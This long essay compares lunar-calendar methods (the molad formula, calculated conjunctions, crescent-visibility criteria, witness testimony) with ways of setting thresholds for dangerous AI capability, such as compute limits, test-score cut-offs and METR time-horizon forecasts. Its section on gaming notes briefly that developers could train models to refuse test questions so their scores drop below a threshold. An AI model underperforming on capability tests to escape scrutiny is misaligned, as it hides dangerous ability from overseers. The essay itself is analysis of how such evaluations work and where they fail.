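As spending on AI grows, more models cross a fixed line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's line by the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the compute developers use for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold, the difference between the European and Californian lines, in about a year and a half.

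Meanwhile developers need less compute for the same ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today, then after *t* months it takes about

*10^25 × 2^(−t/8)*

and after three years roughly 4 × 10^23, a twentieth of the EU's line or less. The estimate has wide error bars, but even a much slower rate would empty the line of its original meaning within a decade.

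Two models from 2024 show both failures, because the EU's presumption covered the weaker one and missed the stronger. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's line. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the line, and in DeepSeek's tests it beat the Llama model on most tasks. The next month DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which had results close to those of OpenAI's o1 and probably still stayed well under the line.

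Both companies' models are old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison is harder to repeat for newer models because the leading American developers rarely publish the figures. Llama 3.1 is still above the threshold, and it will stay there however ordinary its abilities become, because the compute used to make it won't change.

Reasoning training makes the total number of training operations a worse measure of ability. It teaches a model to work through problems at length, and it has added a lot of ability with relatively few operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less than a tenth as much compute on reasoning training for its o1 model, at the high setting, as on pre-training the earlier GPT-4o. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Such growth can't last long, since one or two more tenfold increases would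 bring it level with pre-training and up to the limits of the chip supply. Reasoning training would then make up a noticeable share of the total, but operations of one kind would still add more ability than operations of the other, and a simple sum counts them equally.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether there is any point at which more compute changes the risk a model poses. Nobody has shown that there is such a point at 10^25 or 10^26. Both are round numbers that were near or above the compute used in the largest training runs when officials chose them.

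The analogy with the calendar is weakest here. The Hebrew formula approximates a motion that hardly changes, so it takes about six centuries to drift by an hour. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves in about eight months, so a fixed compute threshold soon corresponds to a higher capability than it did when it was set. The formula's error can also be measured against the moon, whereas there is no agreed measure of danger for checking how far a compute threshold has drifted.

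### Cut-offs on test scores

A test score is a closer measure of what a model can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a formula of this kind, with a cut-off of 55% for hazardous biological knowledge. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with planned safeguards, once one of its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. The best models available at the time scored near 50%, and within a year several companies' models scored well above it.

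Researchers call a test saturated when most models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Toh and Jain also mention contamination, where test questions get into the training data and raise a model's score without improving its ability.

Saturation is less damaging to a threshold than to a league table. If 55% marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, then every model above it needs safeguards, and the need is more urgent when most models are above it. People drop the cut-off because they don't believe that 55% marks the danger. In that case the cut-off was flawed from the start, and saturation exposed the flaw. Magic's version holds up better because passing it led only to more demanding tests, and a cut-off with that purpose is supposed to be reached early.

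A numerical threshold isn't always a fixed formula. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, and for cyberattacks they calculate how much harm AI adds each year. They start with the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which they put at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They describe their other inputs, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, as their own illustrative estimates. Two auditors could both do the arithmetic correctly and get answers that differ by a factor of ten. Money that has changed hands is easier to audit, which may be why OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined artificial general intelligence by $100 billion in profits, but profit is an even worse measure of danger than compute.

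### Why commit in advance

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, so lawmakers have to decide beforehand what speed is too fast. With a standard such as "Don't drive at excessive speed", somebody has to decide what counts as excessive each time a case comes up. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply and leave people who want to obey them guessing. A rule is therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

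The start of the lunar month suits a formula because it has recurred more than twelve times a year for thousands of years, and each new moon is much like the last. There have been few dangerous AI models, and each differs from earlier ones in ways that matter. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours a standard, at least for now. If Kumar and Manning are right about the number of models in 2028, judging every model separately will become burdensome, and even a crude formula for sorting them will look better.

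Kaplow's argument assumes that whoever applies the standard does so in good faith. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that good faith may not be enough. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, and says it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, defending them is the best thing a well-meaning government can do. People foresee this, so they build. The government would do better to bind itself beforehand.

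An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position. The promise may lead legislators to put off a law and researchers to join the company. By the time the model is ready, the company has already paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival is about to release something similar, so a generous reading of the threshold can seem sensible even to honest people. When Anthropic set aside the literal wording of its threshold for Claude Opus 4.7, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the decision was correct or merely convenient, whereas with a formula they could at least have checked the calculation.

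A common formula would also help companies resist competitive pressure. Anterola and colleagues point out that if one company adopts a trigger that is weaker or harder to verify, its rivals face pressure to do the same. If all companies used the same published number, any company that loosened it would have to do so publicly.

Fixing a formula in advance doesn't work if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes, and how to amend the formula is a separate problem. The Hebrew calendar has the opposite problem, because its formula contains a well-known error that no one corrects.

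### Gaming and bad proxies

Unlike the moon, AI developers can change their behaviour in response to a formula. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a compute threshold gives companies a reason to train with less compute to escape scrutiny. Smaller companies and most Chinese ones already have to limit their compute, and many of the techniques they develop for this are free for anyone to use.

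The incentive is real but probably weak. Efficient training saves money, so companies pursue it anyway, and a developer that wants the strongest model it can build won't give up a large share of its compute to avoid some paperwork. The incentive grows with the burden of the duty. A company might well cut a training run by a tenth if crossing the threshold meant months of delay.

Test scores are easier to manipulate. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, or lower the score by training it to refuse them. Keeping the questions secret helps, but then outsiders can't check the result, and easy checking was one of the main reasons for having a formula.

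Ziosi and colleagues describe a more general difficulty for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A formula increases the first risk because it fixes a guess made when people knew least. The Hebrew calendar can tolerate this because a date that is slightly wrong astronomically still serves most of its purpose. Families can keep Passover together on any day, provided they all keep the same one. A threshold for dangerous AI has no such second purpose, so it doesn't protect anyone if every company agrees on a number that picks out the wrong models.

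Toh and Jain's answer is to let compute set "a floor, not a ceiling". A model over the threshold gets at least a certain level of scrutiny, but being under it doesn't certify a model as safe. The EU's law comes close to this, since the Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations. The approach works well for duties that take little effort, such as telling a regulator about a model or running tests on it, because they put little burden on the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold. It works much less well for stopping a release. A company blocked because of an operation count could fairly object if its model could do nothing dangerous and, judging by DeepSeek's models, a stronger one might already be available from a developer under the threshold.

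## Calculating the event without waiting to see it

Unlike a fixed formula, a calculation estimates when the real event happens and improves as astronomers learn more, but most people can't check it and have to trust whoever did it. The AI equivalent is for a developer to estimate from a trend that a model has reached a threshold, or soon will, without waiting for a test to show it.

### The day of the true conjunction

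Chinese calendar-makers used an average new moon, much like the molad, until the seventh century, when they began to calculate the true one. The current rule is in a national standard, GB/T 33661-2017. Each month begins on the day that contains the conjunction, counted from midnight to midnight in UTC+8. The month containing the winter solstice is always the eleventh. In years that need a thirteenth month, the extra one is the first month after the solstice month in which the sun doesn't enter a new sign of the zodiac.

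A calculated calendar needs no witnesses or clear sky, but its dates depend on which time zone is used. The conjunction happens at the same moment everywhere on earth, and when that moment is near midnight, the date can differ between neighbouring time zones.

| Start of month | Clock | Conjunction by that clock | First day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Year 1968 | North Vietnam, UTC+7 | 11:29 p.m., 29 January | 29 January |
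| New Year 1968 | South Vietnam, UTC+8 | 12:29 a.m., 30 January | 30 January |
| Eighth month 1978 | Beijing local time | 11:55 p.m., 2 September | 2 September |
| Eighth month 1978 | China, UTC+8 | 12:09 a.m., 3 September | 3 September |
| New Year 2007 | Vietnam, UTC+7 | 11:14 p.m., 17 February | 17 February |
| New Year 2007 | China, UTC+8 | 12:14 a.m., 18 February | 18 February |

In 1978 many people in Hong Kong still used almanacs that followed the imperial practice of calculating for the meridian of Beijing, where local time is about 14 minutes behind UTC+8. Their eighth month began a day earlier than the mainland's, so they celebrated the Mid-Autumn Festival, which falls on the fifteenth of that month, on 16 September and the mainland on the 17th. The Vietnamese split began when the North moved its calendar to Hanoi's time zone for 1968. The reunited country kept that time zone, and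 its New Year will again come a day before China's in 2030.

In 1985 Vietnam celebrated New Year on 21 January, a month before China did on 20 February. The winter solstice had fallen at 11:23 p.m. on 21 December in Hanoi, which was 12:23 a.m. on the 22nd in Beijing. A new lunar month began on the 22nd in both places, so the solstice belonged to the old month in Vietnam and to the new one in China.

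The disagreement in all these cases was over which clock to use, so better astronomy would not have settled any of them. In rare cases the astronomy matters too. The new moon of late September 2057 will come within about a minute of midnight in China, and nobody can yet be sure of its date because the earth's rotation varies slightly and unpredictably.

### Rival calculations at the Qing court

In 1668 Yang Guangxian headed China's Bureau of Astronomy. He was a fierce opponent of the Jesuits who had previously run it. His deputy, Wu Mingxuan, had calculated the calendar for 1669. Ferdinand Verbiest, a Flemish Jesuit, told the young Kangxi emperor that it was full of mistakes.

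The court could not settle this by reading the two men's mathematics, so it tested them on the length of an upright pole's shadow at noon, which anyone could check. On three consecutive days at the end of December, the shadow ended where Verbiest had predicted. In February 1669 officials compared both men's predictions for the sun, moon and planets with what they observed, and found Verbiest right and Wu wrong on every point. The emperor put Verbiest in charge of the calendar, and the court removed a leap month that Wu had placed at the end of the year.

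None of this tested a conjunction directly, since nobody can see one. But the astronomers used the same theory to calculate the positions of the sun, moon and planets, so mistakes in it were likely to cause errors that people could observe. Both men also had to commit to numbers before anyone took measurements.

### Calculating at Mecca

The times of sunset and moonset differ from place to place, so an Islamic calendar that uses them needs a reference point. The Umm al-Qura calendar uses Mecca, where conjunction must occur before sunset and the moon must set after the sun.

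The calendar needs both conditions because the moon's path is tilted about five degrees from the sun's. The moon can therefore set after the sun even though conjunction hasn't happened yet, or set before the sun even though conjunction happened hours earlier. Between 1999 and 2002 the Saudi calendar used only the moonset condition, so a month could begin before conjunction.

Ahmad Shakir, the Egyptian judge who defended calculation in 1939, also wanted Mecca to be the reference point for the whole world. Hasan (2026), in *Calculated Moon Births*, reads him as requiring both conditions, with the moon setting after the sun "even by one minute". Hasan himself favours the stricter test of whether calculation shows that people could see the crescent under a clear sky.

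### Predicting whether anyone can see the crescent

Both Saudi conditions depend only on geometry. Whether the crescent is visible also depends on eyesight and the atmosphere, so astronomers have to learn from experience when it can be seen. Faid, Mohd Nawawi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Methods in Determining New Hijri Month* that a reliable visibility criterion needs a large collection of past observations.

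According to Hasan, the Babylonians required the moon to set more than 48 minutes after the sun, which is about how much later the moon sets each day. Modern observations put the necessary delay between 22 and 84 minutes, depending on the circumstances. Twentieth-century astronomers used angles instead. For a moon directly above the sun, Fotheringham required a vertical gap of 12 degrees in 1910, Maunder 11 in 1911, and Ilyas 10 in 1984.

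Bernard Yallop, of Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, also took account of how thick the crescent is. His formula is

*q = (V − (11.8371 − 6.3226 W + 0.7319 W² − 0.1018 W³)) / 10*

where *V* is the vertical gap between moon and sun in degrees, and *W* is the width of the crescent in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Both apply at the best moment for looking, which is four ninths of the way from sunset to moonset. The inner bracket is the gap that a crescent of that width needs. A crescent half an arcminute wide needs about 8.8 degrees, and a thinner one needs more. So *q* is a tenth of the surplus or the shortfall. (Hasan prints the formula without the inner brackets, which would make wider crescents harder to see.)

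| Class | Value of *q* | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Above 0.216 | Easily visible |
| B | −0.014 to 0.216 | Visible in perfect conditions |
| C | −0.160 to −0.014 | May need binoculars or a telescope |
| D | −0.232 to −0.160 | Will need binoculars or a telescope |
| E | −0.293 to −0.232 | Not visible even with a telescope |
| F | −0.293 or below | Too close to the sun |

Hasan writes that the classes rest on thousands of confirmed sightings and failures, but Yallop's 1997 paper used 295 records. Hasan puts the accuracy of such predictions at 99 to 100%. That is believable for classes A and F, where the answer is rarely in doubt, but it can't be right for class B or C, where the predictions depend on atmospheric conditions and the observer.

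### One evening under three criteria

Singapore shows why a country might calculate the start of the lunar month rather than wait to see the crescent. People there have looked for the crescent since at least 1924, but Zainal, Kamaruzaman and colleagues know of no successful sighting (*Navigating Tradition and Science*, 2023). It rains on 167 days a year, and tall buildings block the western horizon. Singapore switched to calculation in 1974. On the Festival of Sacrifice that year, the mufti was on his way to prayers when he saw a Muslim worker sweeping the floor. The man had no holiday because nobody had known the date in time to declare one.

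It now shares a criterion with Brunei, Indonesia and Malaysia, whose religious affairs ministers meet under the name MABIMS. From 1992, the MABIMS rule required either that the moon at sunset be at least 2 degrees above the horizon and at least 3 degrees from the sun, or that conjunction had happened at least 8 hours earlier. Experts reviewed the rule in 2017 using 737 observations from around the world. The 2021 version raises the minimum altitude to 3 degrees and the minimum elongation (the angle between moon and sun) to 6.4 degrees, and drops the conjunction alternative.

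The four countries first used it to decide the end of Ramadan in 2022. Conjunction was at 4:28 on the morning of 1 May, the 29th of Ramadan in Singapore. At sunset that day, the moon was 4.5 degrees above the horizon and 6.1 degrees from the sun.

| Criterion | What it requires | 1 May 2022 in Singapore | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MABIMS, 1992 | Altitude 2° and elongation 3°, or age 8 hours | 4.5° and 6.1°; over 14 hours | Month ends |
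| MABIMS, 2021 | Altitude 3° and elongation 6.4° | 4.5° and 6.1° | Thirtieth day |
| Yallop | *q* above −0.232, even with a telescope | About −0.5 at best | Thirtieth day |

The value for Yallop's formula is a rough calculation. The crescent was less than a tenth of an arcminute wide, so it needed a vertical gap of more than 11 degrees, and that gap can't be larger than the elongation.

In Singapore, the moon fell short of the new limit by three tenths of a degree, which it covers in a little over half an hour. Singapore fasted for another day and celebrated Eid on 3 May, a day after the other three countries. *Unification of Hijri Calendar Under One Maṭla‘* (Hashim, Abdul Wahab and colleagues, 2025) reports that Malaysia accepted a sighting from Labuan, an island off Borneo, and that Brunei confirmed one with a theodolite, a surveyor's telescope. Zainal and colleagues add that only one of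 Malaysia's 29 observing stations claimed to have seen the crescent.

Four governments that had agreed on the numbers still got different dates. Hashim and colleagues attribute this to differences in practice: Singapore only calculates, Brunei insists on local sighting for the main religious months, Malaysia uses both, and Indonesia treats its whole territory as one place.

The 2021 criterion is also much more generous than Yallop's. A moon exactly on the MABIMS limit would fall well inside his class F. The limit seems to mark where a sighting becomes conceivable, though no one should expect one there. Zainal and colleagues say that MABIMS may change the numbers as evidence comes in.

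### Inferring AI ability from a trend

Scores on individual tests are a poor basis for predicting AI progress. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of two broad tests of knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam and the older MMLU. Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder, but there is no obvious way to work out how much harder. The best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam when the test came out, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. Tests also saturate, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the test can barely register further progress.

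A combined index gets round part of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats each score as the product of a model's ability *A* and a test's difficulty *D*:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))*

Here *s* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the scores at once places every model on a single scale, even if no two of them took the same tests. To forecast, people plot the index against release dates and extend the line to models not yet trained.

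The other common approach uses the length of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then try the same tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the human time turned out to be a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. A curve of roughly this form describes the results:

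*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. Anyone who wants 80% reliability gets a much shorter horizon from the same data. Choosing between them is a convention, like choosing a time zone for the conjunction, and a threshold has to specify which one it means.

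From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. If it remains constant, the horizon after *m* months is

*h × 2^(m/d)*

where *d* is the doubling time in months. The arithmetic is as easy as that of the molad. The difficulty is in knowing whether *d* will hold and what *h* means.

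Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit is the same improvement in AI ability, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. A steady trend in one measure could therefore be an uneven trend in ability itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found such a distortion in METR's time-horizon scale, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

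Trends also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. This is a serious limitation when calculating a threshold for biological weapons, where the work happens in a laboratory and results take weeks.

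Models that tie on an index can also differ considerably in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff graded six models on tasks from their own jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Those two had roughly equal index scores, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the staff's tasks.

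### Why the measures are getting harder to make

To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks that the best models often fail. When models could do an hour's work, METR could hire people to do many harder tasks and time them. Once models can do work that takes a skilled person days, paying someone to complete each new task costs far more, and METR often has only an estimate of how long a person would take.

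Estimates of a model's time horizon can be very imprecise. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

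ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined another source of error, the human times. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Counting people's failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These errors therefore have little effect on estimates of how fast AI is improving, but more on judgments of whether a model has reached a threshold, which depend on the horizon itself.

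By November 2026, METR had published an update that combined much longer tasks with more open-ended ones, whose answers no program can check (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers.

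These additions make the test more like real research but less like a calculation, because somebody now has to judge whether a proposed test is useful or an argument is good, and two judges may disagree. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that some results come long after a model's release and that it may skip some models altogether.

When the task length a model can handle has not been measured, forecasters sometimes calculate it from the model's index score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the converted task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at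 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate was about twelve minutes.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The index may be the wrong starting point, and some of the tasks that staff give a model may be impossible as set. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model could reach 80% on the whole collection. But even if Naam is off by a factor of five, the converted horizons are several times too long for real work, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

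### What a forecast of AI ability needs

These forecasts differ from a lunar calendar's mainly in the theory behind them. Astronomers can calculate a conjunction to the second because they have a theory of gravity tested for more than three centuries on eclipses, planets and spacecraft. No comparable theory connects how an AI model is made to what it will be able to do. A line through past scores only describes those scores, and nothing guarantees that the trend will continue.

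A better comparison might be with the visibility criteria, which are also curves fitted to records. But next year's crescents will be much like last year's, so a criterion seldom has to extrapolate beyond its data. A forecast of AI ability nearly always does, because it concerns models stronger than any that exist. The process that produces the trend may also be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of that estimate as 1.3 to 3 times.

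Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, called for a safety buffer, meaning that tests should give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) away from being dangerous. At the growth rates given earlier for compute and efficiency, a sixfold increase would take perhaps eight or nine months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

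Forecasters can at least check their predictions against later measurements. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. A seven-month doubling time would give about 16 hours after a year, and she raised her middle guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

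She was probably right, but even this check was loose. The old trend implied a horizon of six to seven hours for Opus 4.6, and the confidence interval includes both that figure and her whole forecast range for December. A measurement this imprecise makes a forecast of AI ability hard to refute, whereas Verbiest's prediction could fail publicly because anyone could see where a shadow ended.

An honest estimate computed from the same figures would be a wide range of dates. Suppose a company set a threshold at a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and wanted to know in March 2026 when its models would reach it. Starting from 12 hours, the formula gives a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and seven months if it doubles every four. Starting from the bottom of the confidence interval, the slower rate gives 20 months. If the top of the interval is right, the model had already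 passed the threshold.

If a company published only the middle estimate, its date would have no more support than Wu Mingxuan's calendar. It should publish the whole range, along with its earlier forecasts and how far off each one was. If most of those forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, as Cotra's did, the company has reason to have its safeguards ready by the early end of the range.

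## Relying on direct observation

A company can use a range of dates to decide when to start watching, but somebody still has to notice when a model crosses the threshold. Muslim jurists have long relied on witnesses to fix the start of the month, and they worked out whose word to accept and how many people had to agree. Astronomers have since checked some of the resulting dates, and many of them can't have been right. AI companies also depend on human reports, from experts who probe a model, volunteers in trials and their own staff. These reports are harder to check, because nobody can calculate afterwards what the witnesses should have seen.

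### Whose word can start a month

Usmani's *Establishing the Sighting of the Crescent* quotes the jurist al-Kharshi, who recognised only three ways to start a month: seeing the crescent, hearing testimony from someone who saw it, and completing thirty days. Most people never look for the crescent, so they rely on someone else's testimony to start fasting.

Two hadiths differ on how many witnesses are enough. In one, people were unsure whether Ramadan had begun until a Bedouin arrived and testified that he had seen the crescent. Muhammad asked him only whether he accepted the basic creed of Islam, then had the fast announced. In the other, Muhammad tells people to start and stop fasting if two witnesses testify. The guide *One Ummah, Many Horizons* notes that the twentieth-century hadith scholar al-Albani considered the first report weak and the second sound. The guide gives the positions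 of the four Sunni schools of law roughly as follows.

| School | Witnesses required |
| --- | --- |
| Maliki | Two, both to begin Ramadan and to end it |
| Shafi'i | One to begin, two to end |
| Hanbali | One to begin, and one to end |
| Hanafi | One if the sky is cloudy; a large number if it is clear |

The Hanbali entry is doubtful. Usmani quotes Ibn Qudamah, one of the school's leading jurists, as holding that people should not stop fasting on one man's word. The Hanafi entry also has a variant that accepts two upright witnesses under a clear sky.

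Shafi'i jurists require more evidence to end Ramadan than to begin it, partly because people are tired of fasting and want the festival to come, while few are in a hurry to start. The rule therefore sets a higher standard of evidence when witnesses have a reason to want a particular answer.

The Hanafi rule requires more witnesses when the sky is clear and the crescent is easier to see. If the crescent is there, many people should see it, so a lone sighting is doubtful. Under cloud, one person may have looked through a gap that nobody else had.

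A witness must also be upright. The Saudi scholar Ibn Uthaymin defined this as meeting one's religious obligations, committing no major sins and not persisting in minor ones. Hanbali jurists treat men and women as equal witnesses to the crescent because they regard sighting it as a religious matter, like transmitting hadiths.

These requirements screen out liars better than they screen out honest people who are mistaken. The Jewish court that once began each month on testimony tried to screen out both. According to the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, the judges questioned the two witnesses in each pair separately. They asked the elder where the moon stood relative to the sun, how high it was, which way it leaned and how wide it was, then questioned the second witness and compared the answers. Rabban Gamaliel, who headed the court, kept pictures of the moon's shapes on his wall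 and asked untrained witnesses which one they had seen. The court at first accepted testimony from anyone, but after sectarians tried to mislead the judges, it accepted only witnesses they knew.

Modern observers answer similar questions on their report forms, including when the crescent appeared and disappeared, where its horns pointed and what instrument they used. Someone who imagined or invented the crescent will probably get some details wrong.

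### Sightings of a moon that wasn't there

Doggett and Schaefer (1994), in *Lunar Crescent Visibility*, analysed five organised Moonwatches, in which more than 2,000 people across North America looked for the thin crescent. For each Moonwatch, they worked out the line along which a normal observer had an even chance of seeing the crescent, then compared it with the predictions of various visibility criteria. Ancient and medieval rules did badly. Schaefer's own model, which is based on the physiology of the eye and the local conditions, predicted the line best.

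They also found that calendars relying on observation tend to start months early. One reason is probably that a single mistaken report can start a month, but one person missing the crescent can't delay it if others see it. If 100 people look on an evening when the crescent is invisible, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Adding observers makes a false start more likely unless the rules also require more of them to agree.

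The errors in official dates can be large. Guessoum and Meziane, in *Visibility of the thin lunar crescent*, checked 115 dates that Algeria's authorities declared for religious occasions between 1963 and 2000. For 20 of them (17.4%), the crescent was not in the sky. More than half implied a sighting that broke an all-time record or went beyond an absolute limit of visibility. About 80% were wrong by most visibility criteria, though those criteria are themselves estimates. Guessoum and Meziane add that error rates were higher in the Middle East.

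Schaefer wrote in *Crescent Wars*, the abstract of a talk, that most Ramadans of the previous two decades had begun on the basis of sightings reported before the new moon. The abstract gives no data, and he may have counted only the country that began earliest each year.

Shaikh describes one such case in *Hilal Sighting in Saudi Arabia*. Around 1998 the Saudi government set up sighting committees, each with a religious scholar, an astronomer, a representative of the city government and volunteers. But the courts went on accepting testimony from any Muslim. In January 2000 Shaikh joined the Mecca committee on a hilltop on the evening that would decide the end of Ramadan. None of them saw the crescent, and the moon set before the sun. When they got back to the city, they heard that the festival would be the next day. The conjunction came more than three hours after sunset that evening, so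 whoever reported the crescent can't have seen it.

Shaikh also heard that the same few people made the unusually early reports every year. If so, the authorities were unintentionally choosing the most excitable witnesses by acting on the first report. The next year, according to Shaikh, the authorities rejected several early witnesses because a solar eclipse showed that the moon could not have been visible.

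Honest mistakes are easy to make because a very young crescent barely looks like one. Caldwell and Laney (2001), in *First Visibility of the Lunar Crescent*, describe what the naked eye sees as a small, elongated, indistinct brightening against a mottled twilight sky. Within a degree or two of the horizon, a hundredth of the moon's light or less gets through the air. Observers also differ in eyesight, experience, and whether they look in the right place at the right time.

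A mistake in 1984 left many people in Saudi Arabia with a Ramadan of 28 days, which is shorter than any lunar month. The observer responsible later told the astronomer Ayman Kordi that he had seen two points, one above the other, and had taken them for the tips of the crescent. Arab News' *Sighting of Ramadan crescent* (2019) reports that Kordi and a colleague calculated the positions for that evening and concluded that the man had seen Mercury and Venus. Kordi thinks expectation plays a part in such illusions, because people know the new month is due.

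Observers also miss crescents that are there. *Confirmation methodology for a lunar crescent sighting report* tested a model of the sky and the human eye against 1,868 records. The model matched 93% of the successful sightings but only 73% of the failures. Errors in the model must explain some of the remaining failures, and in others, observers probably missed a crescent they could have seen.

People also tend not to record failed attempts to see the crescent. Faid, Nawawi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and review of modern lunar crescent visibility criterion*, collected 8,290 observations, of which 5,267 are sightings and 3,023 are failures. The true share of failures is presumably higher. Even the record for the youngest moon seen depends on which reports one accepts. Schaefer (1996), in *Lunar crescent visibility*, accepted a naked-eye sighting 15.0 hours after conjunction, while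 Caldwell and Laney still gave the record as 15.4 hours five years later.

### How much a witness is worth

The value of a report depends on how likely the event was before anyone reported it. Let *p* be the chance beforehand that the crescent is visible, *d* the chance that an observer reports a visible crescent, and *f* the chance that an observer reports one that isn't visible. If *n* observers all report the crescent, and their errors are independent, the chance that it really was visible is

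*p dⁿ / (p dⁿ + (1 − p) fⁿ)*

Suppose *d* is 80% and *f* is 15%. The table shows the result for an evening when the crescent is unlikely and one when the odds are even.

| Witnesses who agree | 5% chance beforehand | 50% chance beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 22% | 84% |
| Two | 60% | 97% |
| Three | 89% | 99% |

On an evening when the crescent is unlikely to be visible, a witness who reports seeing it is probably wrong, even if that witness is right most of the time. In 1,000 such evenings, the crescent is visible on 50, and the witness reports it on 40 of them. The witness also reports it by mistake on 142 or 143 of the other 950 evenings, so fewer than a quarter of the reports are true.

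The 15% used for *f* is an assumption. Neuhäuser and Kunitzsch (2014), in *A transient event in AD 775 reported by al-Ṭabarī*, cite Doggett and Schaefer for the claim that some 15% of reported sightings can be wrong, even from experienced observers. That figure is the share of reports that are false, whereas *f* is the share of evenings without a visible crescent on which an observer reports one anyway. The two can differ greatly, as in the example, where *f* is 15% but 78% of the reports are false.

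The same arithmetic supports the Hanafi rule. If two people look at a clear sky and only one sees the crescent, the chance that it was visible falls from 22% to about 6%. If the witness has three companions who don't see it, the chance falls below 0.5%. Under thick cloud, the companions' failure to see the crescent is only weak evidence against the sighting, because they would probably have missed it even if it was there.

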